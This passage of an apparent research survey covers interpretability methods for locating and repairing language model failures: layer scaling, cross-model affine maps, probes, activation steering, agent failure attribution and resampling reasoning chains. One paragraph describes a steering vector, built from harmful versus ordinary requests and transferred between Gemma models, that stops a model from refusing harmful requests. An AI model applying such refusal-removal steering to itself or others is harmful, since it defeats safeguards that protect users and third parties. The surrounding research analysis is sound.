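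Without a clean copy, the method has to intervene. It makes one layer's contribution slightly weaker or stronger and measures the effect on the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answers a higher probability. If $F_l(h_l)$ is what layer $l$ adds to the hidden state $h_l$, the altered model computes

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \alpha F_l(h_l)$$

with eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1.4, where 1 would leave the model unchanged. In a healthy layer this makes little difference. In a damaged layer, the loss rises when $\alpha$ is above 1 and falls when it is below 1, because the layer is adding something harmful. The program sums the sizes of the eight changes and flags a layer whose total is far above the rest.

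Using 256 MMLU questions, the method found the right layer for all eight single faults, four in each model. It also found both damaged layers in two tests with a pair of faults, and raised no false alarm on an undamaged model. It can't identify which weight is at fault.

Switching off the damaged layer raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, 10 points below its original level, and the larger model's from 3.9% to 56%, 13 points below its original 69%. In these cases, the failure originated in the layer where the repair was made. The repair didn't fully restore accuracy, presumably because the layer had also been doing something useful.

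Eight successes out of eight are consistent with a true success rate as low as 63%, and these faults were unusually easy to notice. A model that gets one hard math problem wrong usually still answers other questions well, and it may have no single layer that stands out.

### Matching hidden states of different sizes

So far, the two models have always had the same shape. A smaller model usually has shorter hidden states and fewer layers, so a program can't simply copy a state across. In Google's Gemma-2 family, for example, a hidden state has 2,304 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers can convert one into the other with an affine map, which multiplies the small model's state by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant vector $p$:

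$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\,h_{\text{small}} + p$$

Researchers find $A$ and $p$ by running the same text through both models and minimising the distance between the converted states and the large model's actual states. The models need to split text into the same tokens so that positions match. Researchers also have to choose which layers to match, and they usually pair layers at about the same relative depth.

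A steering vector is often the difference between two hidden states, or between two averages of them. For such a difference, $p$ cancels:

$$(A h_1 + p) - (A h_2 + p) = A(h_1 - h_2)$$

Suppose $A$ turns $(x, y)$ into $(x, 2y, x + y)$ and $p$ is $(5, 5, 5)$. Applying $A$ and then adding $p$ turns the states $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ into $(8, 7, 9)$ and $(6, 7, 7)$, which differ by $(2, 0, 2)$. Applying $A$ alone to the original difference, $(2, 0)$, also gives $(2, 0, 2)$.

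Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used such a map to steer Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B. The paper's formula for converting a steering vector adds $p$ anyway. In the example this would produce $(7, 5, 7)$, which mixes the intended change with an unrelated constant. If their code follows the formula, the effect on their results depends on the size of $p$.

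In one experiment, researchers built a vector from the difference between the small model's states on 128 ordinary requests and on 128 harmful ones. Adding a vector like this can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They converted the vector, added it to the larger model's states, and had GPT-4.1 rate whether the responses were harmless. They report that the converted vector worked as well as one built in the larger model itself. Each average covers only 15 responses, so the standard error can be as high as 13 percentage points, and a moderate difference would be hard to detect.

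They also compared converted and directly built vectors on a set of multiple-choice tasks. For most tasks, the larger model's preferences between the two answers were highly correlated under the two kinds of steering. This doesn't show much by itself. The correlation would be perfect with no steering at all, so it would also be high for two vectors that both had very little effect.

Bello and colleagues propose that models trained on similar data with the same tokens generally have hidden states related in this way. They also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, who got mixed or negative results with affine maps. Even if a map fits well, its matrix takes in only 2,304 numbers, so it can produce changes in at most 2,304 independent directions. That leaves at least 1,280 directions in the larger model's states that the smaller model can't change. If the larger model's mistake lies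 in those directions, no converted state can correct it directly.

### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covered a much larger difference in model size. It used Qwen3 models, which often stop to check their work with words like "Wait" or "But". To reduce this checking, Vitenko built a steering vector in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The vector comes from a pair of auxiliary models, one that describes a hidden state in words and another that rebuilds a hidden state from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt about its work, and replaced the end of each description with a prediction that the solution would simply continue. The vector is the scaled average of the 35 differences between the rebuilt states (edited minus original). A program adds it at paragraph breaks while the model reasons. With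 the vector added, the small model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

To move the vector into larger models, Vitenko multiplied it by the matrix of an affine map and left out the constant, as the algebra above requires. The table gives accuracy changes in percentage points. The middle three columns are for 400 problems from the MATH test set, and the last is for 128 harder competition problems.

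| Qwen3 model | Accuracy without steering | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved | Change on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 90.2% | −2.1 | 30.2% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 97.8% | −0.1 | 31.9% | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 99.0% | −0.6 | 30.2% | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 99.2% | −0.8 | 35.1% | −5.6 |

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the outputs 4% to 7% longer, so the shorter outputs don't come from the map or from disturbance alone. In the 8B model, the converted vector shortened outputs more than a vector built by comparing the model's own states before "Wait" with its states before ordinary steps, which shortened them by 26.7%. However, Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each model, and all the models belong to one family.

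This is good evidence that a direction from a small model can keep its effect in a model more than 100 times its size. But double-checking is a general habit, and diagnosing a failure means finding what went wrong on a particular problem. The vector also didn't repair the models' failures, and it made all four models less accurate on the competition problems. This may be because it removed checks that would have caught mistakes, though Vitenko's tests don't rule out other side effects of the steering.

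### Reading a larger model through a smaller one

A second model can also help interpret a hidden state. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted a hidden state from one run into a separate prompt designed to elicit a description of it. The prompt might give a few names with short descriptions and end with a placeholder for the inserted state, so that the model continues the pattern by describing what the state represents. The two runs can use different models, and in some experiments they used a larger model to explain the states of a smaller one from the same family. In a separate use of the method, they corrected some errors on multi-step reasoning questions.

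Vitenko worked in the opposite direction, using the 1.7B model's auxiliary pair to read larger models. One affine map converted a larger model's state for the small describer, and another converted the rebuilt state back. On ordinary web and chat text, the rebuilt states captured 33% of the variation in the 8B model's states and 39% in the 30B model's, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own. Reasoning text was harder even without a change of model, with only 30% captured on the 1.7B model's own reasoning.

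For diagnosis, the descriptions need to reveal something about the larger model that isn't obvious from the text. Vitenko tested this at about 964 paragraph breaks per model, where the small and the larger model had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The descriptions of their states differed accordingly, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The descriptions were mostly about the text that both models had read.

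None of the studies described here uses a smaller model's activations to locate a larger model's failure. Bello and colleagues use them for steering, as does Vitenko, who also uses the small model's describer to read larger models' states. Prakash and colleagues come closest to locating a shortfall, but they patch from the more accurate model into the less accurate one, and the two are the same size.

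An experiment to fill this gap could start with problems that the smaller model gets right and the larger one gets wrong. Researchers would convert the smaller model's states, insert them into the larger model at different layers and positions, and see where the answer changes. As in the translation experiment, they would need to compare the effect with that of inserting states from unrelated problems that have the same answer. They would also need to check how much the conversion loses. When Vitenko converted larger models' states into the 1.7B model's format and back, without describing them in between, the states kept only 58% of their variation in the 8B model and 69% in the 30B one. A patch that loses this much might change an answer by disturbing the larger model, regardless of what the smaller model had computed. Giving the larger model a weaker model's written reasoning avoids the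 conversion, because the larger model can read it directly.

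## Can a small classifier find and correct a faulty internal state?

Activation patching needs activations copied from a successful run. A linear probe might avoid this requirement if it can decode the right answer from the hidden states of a failed run. A program could then shift the hidden state towards that answer and run the later layers. This method has worked on some tasks but not others.

### Training a probe

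In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested the idea on prompts that list eight nouns, each paired with an action word, as in "lamp: carry". Each prompt also includes some random tokens and ends with a question such as "The task for lamp is:". A program draws new pairs for every prompt, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

The probe works at one layer. It takes the hidden state $h$ at the last token, gives each of the 25 possible action words a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

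$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ until the right word gets a high probability on labelled examples. The language model doesn't change. The researchers trained a probe at every layer on 200 prompts, used another 200 to choose the best layer, and measured the accuracy of that layer's probe on a final 200. Choosing the layer on the final set would have favoured whichever one happened to do well there and overstated the result.

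Guessing among the eight listed words would be right 12.5% of the time. On prompts that a model got wrong, the probe beat this by 19.6 percentage points, averaged over 14 models (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6). Its median accuracy was 29%, so for a typical model it missed most of the failures. To check that the probe wasn't just picking up any word in the prompt, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed the noun in the question. The probe's answer changed to match the noun much more often than guessing would. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a similar task recovered the right value in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong.

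### Why reading a property doesn't show that the model uses it

Later layers may use the right answer stored in a hidden state even when the model's output is wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 and the hidden state stores it exactly. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0, and −1 when the right answer is 1. It therefore always outputs 0, and a probe on the hidden state can recover the right answer every time the model is wrong. The later layers still use the stored information, because the score for answer 1 is higher when 1 is right, but that score is always below the score for answer 0.

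Two probes tested whether Pythia-1.4B loses information in its last step, which turns the final hidden state into output scores. Across 193 of the model's failures, the probe on the hidden state was right in 14.0% and the probe on the output scores in 18.1%. These results give no sign that the last step discards the answer, but with only 20 training examples per word, the test could have missed a moderate loss.

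The direction that best detects a property may also be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose a property raises two numbers in the hidden state by 2 each, and for other reasons the first number varies with variance 4 and the second with variance 1. The best linear probe divides each increase by the variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 2, so it relies mostly on the second number. If the later layers use only the first number, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction changes that number by 0.24. The same push along the difference between the average hidden states with and without the property changes it by 0.71.

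In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the direction given by the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well.

### Pushing the hidden state towards the decoded word

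Ravulapalli and colleagues use the probe to choose a target and class averages to set the direction. Let $e$ be the word the model emitted and $\hat{c}$ the word the probe decoded. For each word, $\mu$ is the average hidden state over training prompts where that word was the right answer. If the two words differ, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

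and runs the remaining layers. If they agree, it does nothing.

For example, the state $h = (8, -6)$ has length 10. If the averages are $(1, 1)$ for the emitted word and $(4, 5)$ for the decoded one, their difference is $(3, 4)$ and the unit vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the push has length 5, which is a large change because it is half the length of the state. The new state is $(8, -6) + (3, 4) = (11, -2)$.

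The test prompts each had six pairs and 256 code-like distractor tokens, so random guessing among the six words would score 1/6 (0.167). Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 0.168 (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). The last three columns show the share of wrong answers that each kind of push corrected.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Correct answers kept | Probe's target | Random direction | Correct target |
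|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.32 → 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.32 → 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.49 → 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 → 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.32 → 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
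| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The method kept between 64% and 97% of correct answers. Losing the rest matters most in models that are usually right. For example, Qwen2.5-14B got about 44 of its 400 test prompts wrong. The push corrected about 23 of those answers but made about 20 correct ones wrong.

The last column helps to explain the weak results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a push towards the correct word repaired 94% of failures, so the main problem was that the probe often chose the wrong word. In DeepSeek-Coder, a push towards the correct word repaired only 18%, so pushes at that layer had little effect on the answer, whichever word the probe chose. A separate implementation that used the same layer setting for every model had the same problem with four small models outside the Pythia family. Pushes towards the correct word repaired at most 38% of their failures,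 and pushes towards the probe's choice repaired at most 19%.

The experimenter supplied the answer for the last column, so a high score there doesn't show that the model held it. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the test on versions of Pythia-1.4B saved earlier in training. At step 8,000, the correct target already repaired 239 of 298 failures, but the probe's target repaired only 56 and a random direction 12. Using the probe's target also lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. By the end of training, the correct target repaired 241 of 271 failures, the probe's target 174 and a random direction 21. Ravulapalli and Chadha say these results don't identify where the model's normal computation fails.

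Disagreement between the probe and the model's output can also be used to detect failures. Its AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. It was only 0.025 higher (interval −0.025 to 0.078) than that of the output's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities and can be computed without a probe or labels.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried the repair in text by stating the decoded pair in the prompt before the question. This raised accuracy on six models by 0.205 on average, while inserting a wrong pair lowered it by 0.096. DeepSeek-Coder rose from 0.28 to 0.69, which is puzzling because, with the same prompt settings, the main probe had found the right word in only 14% of the model's failures. If a repair required the right word, accuracy could hardly have passed 0.38. Perhaps the probe did better in this test, or the inserted line helped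 in some other way. The researchers didn't keep the prompt-by-prompt records that might settle this.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent log

Language models often work on a task together as agents. When the task fails, someone has to find the step that caused the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models logs of failed tasks and asked them to name that step. Each log is labeled with the earliest step that caused the failure.

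The probe reads the hidden state at the end of each step, scores how likely that step is to be the faulty one, and picks the step with the highest score. On the shorter logs, which average nine steps, the probe picked the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B with the best of three prompting methods.

To change what the model writes, the researchers use a method they call grafting. It connects two groups of attention heads.

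1. Locator heads are those whose attention, at the last token, falls most heavily on the faulty step. The researchers find them with the labels on the training logs.
2. Writer heads are those that contribute most to the step number the model writes, whether or not it is right.
3. On a new log, the program takes the step that most locator heads attend to, say step 4. It works out which direction raises the score of "4" and adds it to the output of the writer heads.

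Grafting raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on the shorter logs to 30.2%. It beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and log type, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 shorter logs and 28 longer ones. On the longer logs, Qwen 2.5 7B went from two correct answers to three. With prompting alone, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.4% on the shorter logs.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the small models encode the answer but don't output it. Their comparison with prompting isn't quite fair, though, because the probe and the choice of locator heads both use labelled logs and the prompts don't. If errors tend to come early, heads that favour early steps would score well without detecting any error. The paper reports neither a baseline that always picks the most common faulty step, which would test this, nor a control that uses a random direction in the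 writer heads, which would show how many answers change simply because the heads were disturbed.

The graft also pushes the model directly towards a chosen output token. Ravulapalli and colleagues used a similar push at the last layer only to check that their code worked, and it repaired at least 99% of failures. A graft's success therefore mostly reflects how often the locator heads point to the right step, and is weaker evidence about whether a poor connection between the two groups caused the original mistakes.

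### Suppressing one multiplication feature

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for errors in how a model's internal parts influence one another. They replaced each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block using a small number of active features. For each step the model wrote, they mapped which features influenced the output. They then trained a classifier on statistics of these maps, such as the number of active features.

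On arithmetic steps, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.54 for a linear probe on the average hidden state. But errors were rare, so false alarms are a problem. At the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, the classifier flags 37% of correct ones. If 12 steps in 1,000 are wrong, it would flag about 11 of them and about 366 correct steps. A classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than guessing on school word problems.

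They then used the classifier to guide a repair. For the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14, which led to a final answer of 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and its map pointed to a highly active last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

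There were only two such interventions, and neither was compared with a control that changed another feature. In the second, amplifying a multiplication feature corrected a mistake with a minus sign. In the first, only one addition and one multiplication remained after 14, so suppressing multiplication left addition as the obvious next step. The suppressed feature was also in the last layer, where little computation follows. The intervention may have stopped the model from writing the wrong operation without correcting what caused the model to choose it. Zhao and colleagues present the cases as a proof of concept, and two hand-picked repairs can't show much more.

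### Readable hazards that steering mostly failed to correct

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. They gave two models 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards, but a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They describe this as near-perfect knowledge that the model doesn't act on.

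The probe may have relied on easier clues, such as the source of a case or the alarming words in it. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 were hazards. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe also scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little beyond processing the words, so the hidden states may represent alarming words without representing any conclusion that the patient is in danger.

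The number of missed hazards is also uncertain. The researchers used a list of phrases to decide whether a response flagged a hazard. The list included "call your doctor" but not advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, the number of missed hazards in Qwen fell from 79 to 39.

The researchers' clearest negative result comes from the other model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. They changed the values of 20 concepts associated with hazards and compared this with changing random concepts. In Qwen, they added the direction from the average state on missed hazards to the average on detected ones.

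| Intervention | Missed hazards repaired | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard direction at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, hazard direction at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

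Steering with hazard concepts did no better than steering with random ones (p = 0.84). Switching hazard concepts off (the first row) was the best setting for repairs among the strengths tested, even though it should, if anything, make hazards harder to notice. The repairs look like a side effect of disturbing the model.

The results for Qwen were less negative. At strength 5, the hazard direction repaired 10 more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke 6 more than it repaired. At strength 10, the hazard direction's net gain was 15, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction. A fourth method, which used sparse autoencoder features, neither repaired nor broke any cases. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A bug in the code could produce the same result, and a check like the last-layer push in *Legible Failures*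 would help rule that out.

### Why random pushes also repair answers

The comparison with random concepts is needed because any change to a wrong yes-or-no answer counts as a repair. Without it, 17 repairs out of 85 would look like a partial success. A disturbance that flips a quarter of all answers at random will repair about 21 of 85 wrong answers and break about 12 of 47 right ones. When there are six possible words, switching at random from a wrong word to another gives the right one a fifth of the time.

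The usual control changes the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. This is a lenient test because, in a hidden state of 2,500 numbers, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.02 with any given direction (1 is a perfect match), so most of the change may be in directions that barely affect the later layers. Sadeghi and Becker therefore adjust the strength of each direction so that all of them disturb predictions on unrelated text equally. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a similar control and two others, random vectors of the same length and vectors built from examples with shuffled labels. Steering shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls produced shifts near zero.

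A single random direction can mislead because it may have its own effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction changed the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and checks that their results agree.

A push towards a wrong answer is often a harder test than a random push. On the list task, the repair depended on having the right target. But when Ravulapalli and Chadha asked models about the values of variables in real Python programs, pushes towards wrong values also repaired failures in every model they tried. In the model with the cleanest result, pushes towards the decoded value scored 0.49 and pushes towards a wrong value scored 0.33, so much of the apparent success didn't depend on reading the right value.

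### What separates the successes from the failures

The answer in the list task is one word that already appears in the prompt, and each word has its own average state to push towards. The medical task requires free text of up to 300 tokens, and a single push direction has to cover drug interactions, overdoses and every other hazard. The strengths of the pushes aren't comparable either. Ravulapalli and colleagues scale the push to the length of the hidden state, while Basu and colleagues add a vector of fixed length. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of a number in the hidden state was about 0.01 in one model and 4,000 to 7,000 in another, so a push of fixed length can be huge in one model and negligible in another.

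Correction also depends on whether the probe identifies the right answer or only detects an error, because an error signal alone doesn't indicate which answer to steer the model towards. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) could detect a type of failure from hidden states on medical questions, but 29 versions of steering along fixed directions barely changed accuracy on 1,273 questions. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), asking a model to revise the answers that a probe had flagged lowered accuracy by 3%. Accuracy rose by only 1% even when the flagged answers were exactly those that were wrong.

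A warning can still help a model avoid giving a wrong answer. Sadeghi and Becker pushed three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently across samples, the share of "I don't know" responses rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a push in a random direction. Among errors where at least one of five sampled answers had been right, the push towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random push.

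Nobody has yet run the successful method on the medical task, so these explanations remain untested. The method may also depend on the answer being available to copy. On a version of the box task from the cross-model patching experiments, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes read a box's initial contents with 0.54 to 0.87 accuracy, but its contents after later changes with only 0.00 to 0.29. The probes did better on variables tracked through Python programs, recovering the right value in many of the cases that six models got wrong. Even there, they never did better than the models' own output scores.

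## At which step does a chain of reasoning go wrong?

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can look for the failure in the text by cutting it at different points and having the same model continue several times from each cut. If most continuations from an early cut reach the right answer and few from a later cut do, something written between the two cuts made the failure more likely. The method requires a verifier for final answers but no second model, and unlike probing hidden states, it doesn't require access to activations.

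### Continuing from several cuts

Suppose a small model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but 10 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 60. The table shows a made-up solution that ends at 70. The true rate is the continuation success rate after each step, and an investigator wouldn't know it. The last column shows what the investigator might see after sampling 16 continuations from each prefix.

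| Prefix ends with | True rate | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.95 | 15 |
| 1. "There are 50 multiples of 2." | 0.95 | 16 |
| 2. "There are 19 multiples of 5." | 0.90 | 14 |
| 3. "No, 100 / 5 = 20, so there are 20." | 0.95 | 15 |
| 4. "Now I add the two counts." | 0.60 | 11 |
| 5. "50 + 20 = 70." | 0.55 | 7 |
| 6. "So 70 numbers qualify." | 0.25 | 3 |

For a true rate $V$ and $K$ continuations, the standard error of the estimated rate is

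$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

which is 0.125 when $V$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 16. A comparison between two prefixes includes the error of both, so the standard error of the difference is 0.125 × √2, or about 0.18. The difference has to be about twice that, 0.35, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

In the table, steps 4, 5 and 6 each lower the count by four, a fall of 0.25. No single fall stands out, but the total fall from 15 to 3 clearly does. The investigator can tell that the solution became much less likely to succeed somewhere in the last three steps, but not at which one.

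Picking the largest of many falls makes chance findings more likely. With ten prefixes, and so nine neighbouring pairs, at least one pair would show a fall of 0.35 or more about one time in five, even if the true rate were 0.5 at every prefix. A sensible check is to sample fresh continuations on both sides of the largest fall and see whether it reappears. More continuations per prefix also help, but slowly. With 64, chance would still produce a fall of 0.17 or more about one time in five.

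Testing every step of a long solution takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a search that instead cuts the solution in the middle and has the model continue from there several times. If at least one continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first half. A solution of 144 sentences then needs about eight cuts instead of 144. But the search works only if the model almost never recovers from an error. In the example, a quarter of continuations succeed even after step 6, so 16 continuations from any prefix would almost certainly include a success. The search would pass over steps 1 to 5 and identify step 6 as the error.

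### Three meanings of "the step where it went wrong"

The first incorrect statement in the example is step 2, which miscounts the multiples of 5. Step 3 corrects the miscount, so it does not affect the final answer.

The true success rate falls most at step 4, from 0.95 to 0.60. Nothing in step 4 is false, and a correct solution could also add the two counts and then subtract the ten numbers counted twice. But the plan in step 4 includes only the addition, so the model is more likely to leave out the subtraction.

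Step 5 is the last step after which more than half of continuations recover. From there, 55% still correct for the overlap, but after step 6 only 25% do.

Someone checking the solution line by line would want to find step 2, while someone repairing the answer and keeping as much of the text as possible would cut after step 5. Using the counts in the table, the second person would cut one step too early, because the estimated rate after step 5 is only 0.44. Finding the largest fall can be even harder. Showing that the fall at step 4 (0.35) is larger than the one at step 6 (0.30) would take about 1,100 continuations from each of the four prefixes involved.

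Harmless errors like the one in step 2 seem to be common in long reasoning. In the traces that *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analysed, about 89% of the erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer, and two annotator models gave almost the same figure. Often the model had abandoned the line of reasoning that contained the error. An error that does matter can go unnoticed for a while. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model to identify the step that derailed its solution, and warns that a misreading of the problem can look fine for several steps.

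Whether a step is correct depends only on the problem and the text, but the success rate of continuations from that step also depends on the model that writes them. *SCAN* (2025) points out that continuations measure the model's potential to reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a correct step looks wrong if the model rarely solves the problem from there, and a wrong step looks correct if the model later corrects the mistake.

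### Replacing one sentence at a time

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to individual sentences. They chose ten problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, they compared 100 continuations that started just after it with 100 that started just before it, in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place and continued from there.

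A model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a continuation shows little about what would have happened without it. They therefore kept only the continuations in which the new sentence differed enough in meaning, according to a separate model that compares sentences. They then measured how far apart the two sets of final answers were:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

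Here $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that give answer $a$ when the model replaces the sentence, and $q(a)$ is the share when it keeps the sentence. Suppose 60% of continuations give "19" and 40% give "20" when the model replaces the sentence, and 90% and 10% do when it keeps it. The importance is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

This score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or harmed. A sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another can score highly without changing the success rate. To find a failure, an investigator also needs the success rates, which Bogdan and colleagues plot for individual traces.

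On average, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, were more important than calculations or recalled facts. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence, forces an immediate answer and measures how the answers change. Both rankings make sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. In that case, a calculation makes the answer available, but the model was probably going to do it once it had chosen the plan.

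In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model started towards 20, and its success rate declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the rate rose sharply. Forcing an answer there didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. The trace still ended with the right answer.

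The ranking of sentence types was similar in a second model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same ten problems. The model tends to produce the same calculation when it rewrites one, so scores for calculations are based on fewer usable continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become noisy when fewer than about ten remain. But small samples usually inflate this kind of score, so noise probably doesn't explain why calculations scored low. Half the traces were correct, which is a more serious limit for diagnosis. The ranking shows which sentences tend to steer an answer, but provides little evidence about which ones tend to start a failure. *Thought Branches* (2025), a later paper, resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is.

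### Where the first errors appear

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the text of solutions to competition mathematics problems, written by a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They split each solution at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger Google model, labelled each segment as valid or invalid, and people checked the quality of the labels. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the solution from reaching the right answer, which should exclude harmless slips like step 2 in the example. The researchers defined the start of a failure as an invalid segment straight after a valid one.

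More than 85% of error onsets fell within the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. Failed traces were much longer than correct ones, mostly because the model kept writing after the error, and this extra length partly explains why the onsets fell so early. An error in segment 10 is halfway through a trace of 20 segments but only a tenth of the way through a trace of 100.

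Zhu and colleagues then cut each failed trace just before the onset and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. They call these failures locally recoverable and conclude that many failures come from a particular choice in the reasoning rather than from missing knowledge.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft estimate, the fraction of continuations that succeed, from a hard estimate, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Like pass@k, the hard estimate rises with the number of attempts. If the true success rate were 5% for every trace, 19% of traces would look recoverable with four continuations each, and 96% would with 64.

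The figure should also be compared with the success rate from starting over. In a single attempt from the question alone, the same model solved 57% of the problems in AMC 2023 and 13% to 20% in two years of AIME, a harder competition. When the onset comes early, cutting the trace before it leaves little more than the question, so the retained reasoning may not have contributed to a success. In the traces that weren't recoverable, every continuation failed even though it started before the labelled error. Some of those problems may be too hard for the model. In other cases, the prefix may already contain something like step 4, which no reader would mark as wrong.

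*AbductionBench* (2026), which tested eight models on a different kind of reasoning, also found early signs of failure. From the first steps, unresolved contradictions were more common in incorrect chains than in correct ones. This is a correlation, and harder problems might cause both the contradictions and the wrong answers.

### A sharp fall, and a possible cause

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how the success rate changes along failed traces that Qwen3-4B had written for AIME 2026 problems. They cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each prefix. In the traces shown in the paper, the success rate is high for early prefixes, then drops sharply and stays low. They suggest that the drop may mark a branching point after which recovery is difficult, and that a repair should start from a cut before it.

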